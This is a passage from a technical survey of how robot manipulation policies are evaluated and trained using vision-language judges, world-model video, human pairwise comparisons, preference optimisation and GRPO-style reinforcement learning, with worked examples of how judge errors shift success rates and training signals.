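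AutoEval's high agreement comes from a narrow judge in a familiar scene with constant lighting. It doesn't show that a general-purpose judge would do as well in an arbitrary kitchen.

### Judging executions in generated video

Another approach also replaces the robot with a world model, which here means a video generator that predicts the next camera frames from earlier frames and the robot's actions. The policy chooses actions from a real starting image, the world model generates the resulting frames, and the policy chooses its next actions from those. At the end, a VLM judges the generated video.

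In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested this method with GPT-4o as the judge. They used the LIBERO simulator as the ground truth, so they could compare its success rates with those in generated video. They also added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to create worse policies.

| Policy | LIBERO tasks | True success rate | Rate in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
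| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The method underestimated OpenVLA, which had produced some of the world model's training data, and overestimated the noisy versions. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it still ranked policies correctly within each group. But it ranked unmodified OpenVLA below the version with the least noise, with average success rates of 42 and 50 percent in generated video, when their true rates are about 67 and 9 percent. The margins of error are wide, but an evaluation has to get this kind of comparison right.

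The judge probably isn't the main cause of the underestimate. On videos from the simulator itself, GPT-4o recognised 95 percent of the successes and accepted very few failures. A policy that succeeds 91 percent of the time should therefore score about 86 percent, but it scored 69 percent. The rest of the loss comes from the world model, or from GPT-4o doing worse on generated frames than on simulator frames. In some generated videos, objects changed or vanished when the robot touched them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar underestimate by another world model, Ctrl-World, and attributes it to errors in contact and motion.

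The project later took the name WorldGym and moved on to evaluating policies for real robots. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues report in *WorldGym* that success rates in the world model correlate highly with real ones, and that the world model preserves the ranking of policies across different versions, sizes and training checkpoints.

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims only to rank policies correctly, not to estimate their exact success rates. Its world model generates video from the numbers inside the policy's network just before they are turned into motor commands, rather than from the commands themselves. Gemini 2.0 then answers a yes-or-no question about the video. On three tasks, the average correlation with real success rates was 0.942 and the MMRV was 0.044, compared with 0.411 and 0.261 for a conventional simulator. The main comparison covered only four policies, so each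 correlation is calculated from very few points. The internal numbers might also let the world model identify which policy it is simulating and generate successes for the policies that usually succeed.

### Telling the world model's errors from the judge's

Testing the judge on real video with known outcomes separates its errors from the world model's. Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way on real-robot recordings from RT-1. It recognised 81 percent of the successes, compared with 95 percent on simulator video. A policy that always succeeded on such tasks would therefore score only about 81 percent, even with a perfect world model.

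To isolate the world model's errors, people can compare a generated video with a real execution that began the same way. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators score generated videos from 0 to 3, giving the top two scores only to videos whose outcome matched the real one. The researchers found that small errors build up as the world model generates new frames from its own earlier ones, so a video can start convincingly and end with the wrong outcome. A Qwen3-VL-8B model fine-tuned on such scores gave exactly the same score as people on 87.8 percent of more than 5,000 videos. An untuned VLM's ratings of physical interaction, such as contact and friction, did not help identify the better world models.

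A judge of generated video also has to decide which oddities to ignore. The prompt in *World-Gymnast* (2026) tells GPT-4o that the video is model-generated and may contain artifacts. This may stop the judge from failing a policy over a flickering background, but it may also lead the judge to count it as a success when a carrot jumps into the bowl by itself.

High agreement can also come from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), GPT-5 judged a world model's generated versions of 540 executions by six policies, and the resulting success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. But the world model received each policy's action sequence in advance, so the policies never had to respond to flawed generated frames, which could have led them into further mistakes.

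Some newer systems make the two kinds of error harder to separate. The world model in *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* generates future frames and a success indicator together, so there is no separate judge to test.

### Human comparisons as the reference

All these methods need a trustworthy human result to compare with. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) builds one from blind comparisons at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator, who doesn't know which policies they are, then picks the better one, explains the choice and gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100.

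A central server uses an extended Bradley–Terry model to combine the preferences into a ranking. The extension accounts for differences in task difficulty and for policies that are unusually good at some tasks. Without it, a task that neither policy can do would count as evidence that they are equally good.

RoboArena collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 executions. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from this full set more closely than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good result. The check somewhat favours RoboArena because the full ranking uses the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons. Evaluators also often gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because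 it moved more confidently, and a judge that returns only success or failure can't capture that difference.

RoboArena ranks policies without giving their success rates, and its freely chosen scenes make it hard to isolate the effect of one factor, such as camera angle. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also notes that RoboArena covers only one type of robot. RoboColosseum likewise ranks policies using pairwise trials on real robots, and it can prioritize pairs whose order is still uncertain.

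### How a judge's errors change a success rate

Let $p$ be a policy's true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it accepts. The observed success rate is

$$q=p\times\text{TPR}+(1-p)\times\text{FPR}$$

The table applies this to two invented policies, once with the same error rates for both and once with different rates.

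| Case | Policy | True rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | Weaker | 50% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Equal errors | Stronger | 60% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Unequal errors | Weaker | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Unequal errors | Stronger | 60% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 56% |

If the judge has the same error rates on both policies, it ranks them correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 7. The measured gap is the true gap times TPR − FPR, which is 0.70 here. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 770 attempts per policy instead of 385, so the judge has to save enough labour to make up for running twice as many trials. A world model shrinks the gap further. If it generates a success for 80 percent of the attempts that would succeed in reality and 10 percent of those that would fail, it also multiplies the gap by 0.70. Scoring its output with a judge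 that has the same factor leaves 4.9 of the original 10 points.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, the observed success rate $q$ is a straight-line function of the true rate $p$. The observed rates would then have a Pearson correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, apart from sampling noise, even if every one of them was wrong. The high correlations reported for AutoEval and WorldEval are therefore stronger evidence for their rankings of policies than for their success rates.

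With unequal error rates, the weaker policy scores higher, and running more attempts only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Error rates can differ between policies because policies fail in different ways. If judges miss slipped grasps more often than wrong objects, as Navasardyan and colleagues suspect, a policy that often grasps badly will get more false successes than one that often picks up the wrong vegetable.

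Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a difference in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. In their simulation, an arm has to release a cube in a tray, and a common failure is to keep holding the cube above the tray floor. Once the cube is below the rim, the front camera can't show the gap between the cube and the floor. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures when the cube was below the rim and none of 160 when it was above.

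The team then trained the policy only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. Compared with an untrained policy, success rose from 67 to 97 percent, but the judge accepted 50 percent of the remaining holding failures instead of 31 percent. The judge had not changed, and the policy had not trained on its verdicts. The acceptance rate rose because training left a larger share of the failures below the rim. Updating the policy on all attempts, good and bad, raised the rate to 41 percent, so part of the change came from the update method. The effect on the measured success rate was small because so few failures were left, but a similar difference could decide the ranking of two policies that both fail often.

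### What a small human-labelled sample adds

If people label some of the executions, an engineer can estimate both error rates and solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the unequal case, the formula gives $(0.60-0.30)/0.60=0.50$ for the weaker policy and $(0.56-0.05)/0.85=0.60$ for the stronger one, which restores the correct ranking. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula requires a judge that is better than chance, meaning that its TPR is above its FPR.

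The correction amplifies sampling error when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by their difference. On the REASSEMBLE assembly videos, the best judge in FailBench had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, so TPR − FPR was 0.20. Dividing by 0.20 turns a 2-point sampling error in the observed rate into a 10-point error in the corrected one. The estimates of TPR and FPR also have sampling errors, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to shorten it by choosing which examples to label.

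Each policy needs its own labelled sample, drawn at random from its executions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that reusing the error rates from one labelled set for every policy assumes the judge has the same error rates on all of them. That assumption fails in the cases where the judge reverses a ranking.

With such a sample, a method called PPI++ usually makes better use of the labels. It starts from the human success rate in the sample, $\bar{Y}$, and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's success rate on the unlabelled executions and its rate on the sample:

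$$\hat{p}=\bar{Y}+\lambda\,(q_{\text{unlabelled}}-q_{\text{sample}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ increases with how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Suppose people rate 58 percent of the sample as successes, while the judge rates 60 percent of the sample and 62 percent of the rest as successes. With $\lambda=0.6$, the estimate is $58 + 0.6 \times (62 - 60) = 59.2$ percent. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, $\lambda$ would be near zero and the estimate would stay close to the human result.

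To see how much this helps, take the stronger policy from the equal-errors case, with 200 executions labelled by people and another 1,000 scored only by the judge. The approximate 95 percent margins are:

| Method | Centred on | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 executions | 62% (wrong) | ±3.0 points |
| Human labels alone, 200 executions | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Correction with estimated TPR and FPR | 60% | ±8.0 points |
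| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.2 points |

The estimate from the judge alone looks the most precise but is centred on the wrong value. Correcting it with TPR and FPR gives a less precise estimate here than using the 200 human labels alone. PPI++ is as precise as about 340 human labels, so the 1,000 automatic verdicts replace roughly 140 human ones.

For generated video, the labelled sample has to include real executions. Human labels on the generated videos would correct the judge's errors but not the world model's, because a person would also count a generated success that would not happen on the real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies prediction-powered inference, the method that PPI++ refines, to this problem. The policy runs on the real robot in a few randomly chosen environments and in simulated copies of them, and the differences in outcome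 are used to correct the result from many more simulated trials.

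## Preference signals for choosing actions and fine-tuning

Mistakes by a judge can change what the robot does when the judge picks the robot's next action or its output is used to update the policy's weights, but not when it only measures the policy. Many methods that use a judge to choose actions or fine-tune a policy have it compare two options instead of scoring each one.

### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

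A judge that scores images from 0 to 1 has to put every image on the same scale. If dim lighting in one kitchen lowers every score there by 0.2, a nearly finished attempt in that kitchen may score below a half-finished one in a bright kitchen. When the judge compares two attempts from the dim kitchen, both lose 0.2, so their order stays correct.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns such comparisons into utilities. Option 1 beats option 2 with probability $\sigma(u_1-u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their utilities and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. For example, a robot might fail to put a carrot in a bowl in three ways. The carrot lands just outside the bowl in the first attempt ($u=2$), the robot drops it halfway in the second ($u=0.5$), and the robot never grasps it in the third ($u=-1$). The first attempt beats the second with probability $\sigma(1.5)\approx 0.82$ and the third with probability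 $\sigma(3)\approx 0.95$.

In practice, the utilities are estimated from the comparisons. If a judge prefers the first attempt to the second in 8 of 10 queries, the best-fitting difference between their utilities is $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. Random mistakes therefore shrink this difference but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is right more often than wrong. Systematic mistakes, such as preferring any attempt in which the gripper hides the carrot, can reverse it, and collecting more labels then only increases confidence in the wrong order.

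### Learning a reward from comparisons

Querying a large VLM after every step of training would be slow. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, instead used a VLM's comparisons to train a small reward model, which then scored every step. The procedure repeats this cycle:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the program stores the camera images. The reward model starts out random.
2. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of stored images and sends them to the VLM with a short description of the goal.
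3. The VLM describes and compares the two images in free text. A second prompt contains that text and asks for a label: first image better, second image better, or no difference. The program discards pairs with no difference.
4. The labels train the reward model, which gives a utility to a single image, through the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. The program recomputes the reward for all stored steps, and the policy continues its reinforcement learning with the new values.

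The team tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and straightening a rope. Gemini Pro made the comparisons for six of them, but it did poorly on cloth folding, so the team used GPT-4V for that task. The team also trained policies on comparisons computed from each simulator's ground-truth reward. Policies trained on the VLM comparisons matched or beat these on every task except cloth folding. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the hand-written reward also gave the robot credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

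Another experiment directly compared preferences with scores. The same VLM scored single images from 0 to 1, and a reward model learned to reproduce the scores. Policies trained on preferences did better than those trained on scores on all seven tasks. In the drawer task, the VLM had scored most images 0, so the reward model apparently learned to output 0 everywhere, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

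When comparing two images that showed similar progress, the VLM made more mistakes and more often reported no difference. Correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones on every task. The learned reward fluctuated along expert executions, and in the cube task it didn't peak where progress was greatest.

The set-up also made the problem easier than it would be on a real robot. In the drawer task and two others, the simulator left the robot out of the images to focus the VLM on the object. The policies received the simulator's state instead of images.

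According to Liang and colleagues, later methods in this line choose more varied pairs and stop querying the VLM once the reward settles, or have the VLM rank a whole list. But *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that learning from absolute ratings made more effective and efficient use of the VLM's feedback than learning from pairwise preferences, possibly because a rating relates an image to all the others at once rather than to just one.

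### Choosing among candidate actions

A policy that samples its actions can propose several for the same moment, and a judge can pick one before the robot moves, without changing the policy's weights. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to OpenVLA. Its judge, called a verifier, is a 7-billion-parameter VLM that takes the camera image, the instruction and one proposed action, and returns a utility score.

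Nobody labelled the verifier's training data by hand. For moments in the Bridge demonstrations, OpenVLA generated several actions, and a program compared them in pairs. The winner was the action closer to what the demonstrator had done. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 centimetres forward, for example, a proposal of 1.8 centimetres beats one of 1 centimetre. This produced 20 million comparisons. The verifier's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with an extra term:

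$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(R_w-R_l-\alpha(\Delta^*-\hat{\Delta})^2\right)$$

$R_w$ and $R_l$ are the utilities of the winning and losing actions. $\Delta^*$ is the true difference between the two actions' distances from the demonstrator's action, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the difference between their utilities. The extra term trains the verifier to predict how much better one action is than the other. The F1 score on held-out comparisons was 0.85 with $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.83 without the term.

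"Better" here means closer to the demonstration, not necessarily more likely to succeed. If the demonstrator grasped a cup from the left, an equally good grasp from the right counts as a bad action.

On the real robot, the system chooses each action in four steps:

1. OpenVLA generates five actions.
2. A majority vote among them decides whether the gripper opens or closes.
3. The program fits a bell curve to the five movements and draws 16 new ones from it, which is much faster than running OpenVLA 16 times.
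4. The verifier scores all 16, and the robot executes the one with the highest utility.

On four real-world tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, success rose from 14 to 24 of 40 trials (35 to 60 percent). With so few trials, the 95 percent margin on the 25-point gain is about 21 points. In SIMPLER, success rose by 9 points to 47.5 percent, but the team tried several settings and reported the best one for each task, which probably inflates the result. On LIBERO's long tasks, with both the policy and the verifier fine-tuned for them, success rose from 49.8 to 56.5 percent.

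Sampling and checking 16 candidate actions slows the robot down. It takes about 650 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while OpenVLA alone needs 130 to 150 milliseconds for one action. The extra half second matters little when the object is stationary, such as a carrot on a table, but it makes the method unsuitable for fast movements.

Kwok and colleagues also tested the verifier on recorded data, measuring how far each action it chose was from the demonstrator's. In unfamiliar scenes, the verifier trained on comparisons had 6 percent less error than one trained to predict this distance. In familiar scenes, the two were about equal.

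In the same tests, RoboMonkey's choices from 64 candidates had 21 percent less error than OpenVLA's single best guess. V-GPS, an older verifier, got worse once it had more than eight candidates to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain an action that the verifier overrates, and choosing the highest score favors that action. Selection can therefore exploit a judge's errors even when no policy trains on its output.

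### A verifier on the wrong policy

RoboMonkey's verifier learned from OpenVLA's actions, so it may not suit other policies. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired the verifier with π0 in SIMPLER. They used deliberately awkward instructions, such as "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter" to mean putting a Red Bull can on a plate. The table gives average success rates on four familiar tasks and on three tasks with new objects and distractions.

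| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one randomly chosen rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 fine-tuned on reworded instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with RoboMonkey's verifier | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |

The verifier cut π0's success on familiar tasks by more than four-fifths. On "put carrot on plate", the rate fell from 48 percent to zero. Kwok is the first author of both studies, so this criticism of RoboMonkey doesn't come from a rival laboratory, although the newer study presents RoboMonkey's replacement.

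The study gives two main reasons for the collapse. First, π0's actions are distributed differently from the OpenVLA actions in the verifier's training data. Second, π0 plans a chunk of several steps at once, and choosing each step separately breaks up the plan. The tests on recorded data had not revealed this problem. RoboMonkey's verifier had reduced the error of three other policies by 5 to 15 percent in those tests, but they didn't include π0, and the chosen actions had no effect on the situations that followed.

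CoVer, the replacement, learns from matching instead of synthetic preferences. Given a batch of images, instructions and action chunks, it learns to score the chunk that belongs to an image and instruction above the others. Before the robot starts, GPT-4o writes eight rewordings of the user's instruction, which takes about 11 seconds. π0 then proposes five chunks for each rewording. CoVer scores all 40 against the user's original words and picks the rewording with the best average, and the robot executes the best chunk from that group. The final scoring step adds only about 8 milliseconds, but generating the candidates is slow. With the newer policy π0.5, one chunk takes 56 milliseconds and sixteen take 445.

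Some of the gain in any such system may not come from the judge. Liang and colleagues point out that sampling alone can improve results. A policy that always takes its most probable action can get stuck, with the arm hovering motionless, for instance, and a little randomness may free it. In RoboMonkey, the majority vote on the gripper might also prevent some bad grasps before the verifier scores anything.

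An experimenter could separate these effects by generating the same candidates and picking one at random, but neither study reports that control for its robot trials. The random rewording in the table comes close, and it didn't help on average, so rewording alone doesn't explain CoVer's gain. But that version used a single rewording for the whole execution, not CoVer's 40 candidates per decision. For RoboMonkey, the nearest control is V-GPS, which also chose among sampled actions and succeeded in only 30 percent of the real trials, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain RoboMonkey's result either.

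### From preferences to a loss for the policy

Fine-tuning on preferences adds computation only during training, so the resulting policy runs at its normal speed, whereas run-time selection adds computation at every step. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models and which needs no separate reward model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to whole robot executions in *GRAPE*, with OpenVLA as the policy.

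The derivation starts from an ordinary reinforcement-learning goal with a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here OpenVLA after imitation learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different the two policies are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution takes each execution's probability under the reference policy and raises or lowers it according to reward:

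$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a robot, this step is exact only if the policy's choices fully determine what happens, because no policy can change the odds that a wet carrot slips. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}+\beta\log Z$$

Computing $Z$ would require a sum over all possible executions. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. If the winner $\tau_w$ and the loser $\tau_l$ have the same instruction and starting scene, $Z$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy being trained and the reference:

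$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right]\right)$$

The probability of an execution is the product of its action probabilities and the probabilities of how the world responds. The world responds the same way to both policies, so that part cancels as well, and each log-ratio becomes a sum over steps:

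$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,g)}$$

OpenVLA already computes these probabilities when it chooses action tokens. At the start of training, the two policies are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the winner's total log-probability by 6 and lowers the loser's by 4. The bracket is then 10, the predicted chance that the winner is better is $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, and the loss falls to 0.31.

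Training on a single comparison pushes up the probability of every action in the winning execution and pushes down the probability of every action in the losing one, including a good grasp made before the robot dropped the carrot. If the winning execution contains a similar grasp, the two effects partly cancel. The loss also falls if both executions become less likely, as long as the losing one does so faster. The lost probability then goes to actions that nobody compared.

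### How GRAPE decides which execution is better

GRAPE still needs somebody or something to rank the executions. Zhang and colleagues add up three terms:

$$R(\tau)=\lambda_1\log\pi(\tau)+\lambda_2\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i}+\lambda_3 I_{\text{success}}$$

A VLM divides the task into $S$ stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it and placing it on a plate. Vision models locate keypoints in the images, such as the positions of the grape and the plate. GPT-4o then uses these keypoints to write a cost function $C_i$ for each stage, which can penalise collisions or long detours. The product of the stage scores $e^{-C_i}$ is $e^{-(C_1+\dots+C_S)}$, so a given cost counts the same in any stage. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the product as a way to capture how early mistakes affect later stages.

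The policy's log-likelihood term, $\log\pi(\tau)$, is higher for executions that the policy is more likely to produce. It also tends to favour short executions, since each additional action lowers the total.

**Task success.** $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't. This value is an input to the formula. A simulator can supply it, but on a real robot a person or another judge has to.

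The published weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 2. Here is how they would rank three invented executions:

| Execution | Log-likelihood | Total cost | Success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot in the bowl, clear path | −120 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.806 |
| Carrot in the bowl, cup knocked over | −120 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.801 |
| Carrot dropped | −90 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.900 |

The order is sensible, but the cup makes a difference of only 0.005, which half a unit of log-likelihood would outweigh. A success can also rank below a failure if its log-likelihood is more than about 200 lower. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the weights to make all three terms contribute comparably, so their code presumably scales the costs differently from the printed formula.

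For each task, the policy makes five attempts, and the best and worst form a preference pair for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned policy can then make new attempts for another round. The preference sets were very small. In the real-robot experiment, 75 attempts at 15 tasks yielded 15 pairs, or 30 executions, for training.

### What preference fine-tuning achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested GRAPE on a real arm with ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, many of which involved new objects, backgrounds or movements. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3 percent of attempts, compared with 32.3 percent for OpenVLA fine-tuned only by imitation and 39.3 percent for a version of DPO that used preferences about single steps. The abstract's larger figures, gains of 51.79 percent on familiar tasks and 58.20 percent on new ones, are relative increases. The 18-point gain over imitation is surprising from so few comparisons,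 although each comparison covers every step of two executions.

In SIMPLER, the team removed parts of the ranking one at a time:

| How the pairs were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full ranking | 43.1% |
| Without the policy's likelihood | 38.6% |
| Without keypoint costs | 36.8% |
| Without task success | 34.4% |
| A random success paired with a random failure | 34.6% |

Pairing successful and failed attempts at random did no better than ignoring success, so knowing which attempts succeeded is necessary but not sufficient. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and two more rounds raised the average only from 43.1 to 44.9 percent.

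Changing the penalties changed what the robot learned. A version with stricter collision penalties reduced the collision rate in real trials from 53 to 30 percent, and its success rate still rose from 35 to 54 percent. A version tuned for short paths needed fewer steps but collided slightly more often than the original policy.

GRAPE started from a weak policy, which left plenty of room for improvement. On LIBERO, where OpenVLA already performed better, the relative gain was only 7.4 percent. OpenVLA-OFT gained more on that benchmark through imitation alone, so for this backbone a better action format helped more than preference training.

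The method is also harder to apply to newer policies. The DPO loss requires the probability of an action, which π0 and other flow-matching models don't directly give, so the loss needs an approximation or a different form. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) applies preference alignment to diffusion policies, which are related to flow-matching models, and notes that DPO-style methods avoid a reward model but still need paired feedback. *SmoothVLA* (2026) lists the cost of collecting human preferences for robot executions among the main obstacles, and generates its preferences automatically, as GRAPE does.

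Repeated rounds can take a policy well beyond its starting behaviour. In *PrefPI* (2026), a robot that could barely throw an object threw it much farther after 14 rounds of preference-guided steering. The gain was larger than in GRAPE's later rounds, perhaps because comparing throwing distances gives a clear winner in almost every pair.

Fine-tuning a VLA on a new task can also make it worse at following requests about how to do the task, such as where to grasp an object. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning had this effect even as it raised task success. The paper proposes training a model to recognise such preferences, freezing it and using it to label the new demonstrations. In simulation, the resulting policy followed the requested preference 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning,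 and task success was about the same.

### The better of two failures

GRAPE still pairs the best and worst of its five attempts at a task when all five fail. The loss then makes the better failure more likely, although the robot should do neither. This can be useful at first, since a robot that drops the carrot beside the bowl is closer to the goal than one that never grasps the carrot. But the comparison gives the policy no signal that the task is unfinished.

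Run-time selection has the same limitation. In another simulated test of CoVer, Kwok and colleagues had π0.5 place two blocks on a tray. CoVer's choices raised average progress from 33 to 44 percent, but the success rate rose only from 0 to 0.7 percent. The verifier picked better actions, but almost none of the policy's candidates would have completed the task. The robot also has to execute one of the candidates even if all of them are bad, unless the system has a separate rule for stopping.

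A Bradley–Terry utility can't determine when to end an execution or count a success, because only differences between utilities have meaning. Those decisions also require a judgment of whether the task succeeded, which is why Robometer predicts success separately from preference and GRAPE adds a success term to its ranking.

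## Reinforcement learning on a judge's rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new executions, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The judge's scores therefore affect the executions it scores later.

### One training step

Many recent systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for language models in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It suits OpenVLA because OpenVLA also emits tokens with known probabilities. One training step has four parts:

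1. The policy attempts the same instruction several times from the same starting scene. It samples its action tokens at random, according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. The judge gives each execution $i$ a score $R_i$.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that actions from executions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions from the others become less likely.

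The updated policy then produces a new group. In the fourth part, the loss for an action $a_t$ in execution $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\min\left(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_t,g)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced the group. For OpenVLA, the probability of an action is the product of its seven token probabilities. The clip function limits the change. With $\epsilon=0.2$, if an action had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not lower the loss any further.

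Suppose a policy attempts "put the carrot in the bowl" eight times and succeeds once. In one of the seven failures, the carrot lands behind the bowl, and the judge scores this as a success. Two executions then score 1 and six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first two get an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx 1.73$ and the other six get $-0.25/0.433\approx -0.58$. The table compares this with a correct judge and with one that misses the real success.

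| Execution | Correct scores | Carrot behind the bowl scored as success | Real success missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot in the bowl | +2.65 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Carrot behind the bowl | −0.38 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Each of the other six failures | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0 |

The false positive gets as much credit as the real success, so training makes every action in it more likely, including the release behind the bowl. It also reduces the real success's advantage by about a third. The false negative does less harm here because all eight scores are 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

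Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn noise into a training signal. If a judge scores the progress of eight equally bad attempts between 0.10 and 0.12, their advantages will be about as large as if the scores had ranged from 0 to 1.

A simulator can easily start every attempt from the same scene by restoring a saved state, but on a real robot somebody has to put the objects back each time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses the same clipped loss, doesn't need groups of attempts from the same scene. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value $V$ of each observation. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is $r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$, so different steps of one execution can get different advantages.

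Flow-matching policies such as π0 don't directly give the probability of an action, which is needed to compute $\rho_t$. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, therefore add a little random noise at each of the ten steps in which such a policy turns random numbers into an action, with a small network setting the amount. The result of each step then follows a bell curve, so its probability is known and $\rho_t$ can be computed. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, as a side effect, PPO-style training trains the action generator of such policies only at the particular steps used during the executions, whereas imitation covers the full range between noise and action.

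### Rewards from the simulator

Rewards from the simulator's own state show what reinforcement learning can achieve with almost no reward errors. Two well-known systems use them, SimpleVLA-RL and RIPT-VLA, the method of *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). According to *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SimpleVLA-RL uses a variant of GRPO, and RIPT-VLA uses a related method, leave-one-out REINFORCE. In leave-one-out REINFORCE, an execution's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others in its group. In the carrot example, the two executions with a score of 1 would get $1-1/7\approx 0.86$ and the rest would get $0-2/7\approx -0.29$. The ratio between these two advantages is the same as in GRPO, so this method is no safer against a false positive.

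In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) leave the VLA unchanged during reinforcement learning, partly because training it directly takes so much memory. For each task, they train a small network that adds a correction to the VLA's action, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. To collect training data, they let the VLA act alone for a random number of steps before the corrected policy takes over. They then fine-tune the VLA by ordinary imitation on the resulting executions, which show how to recover from its own mistakes.

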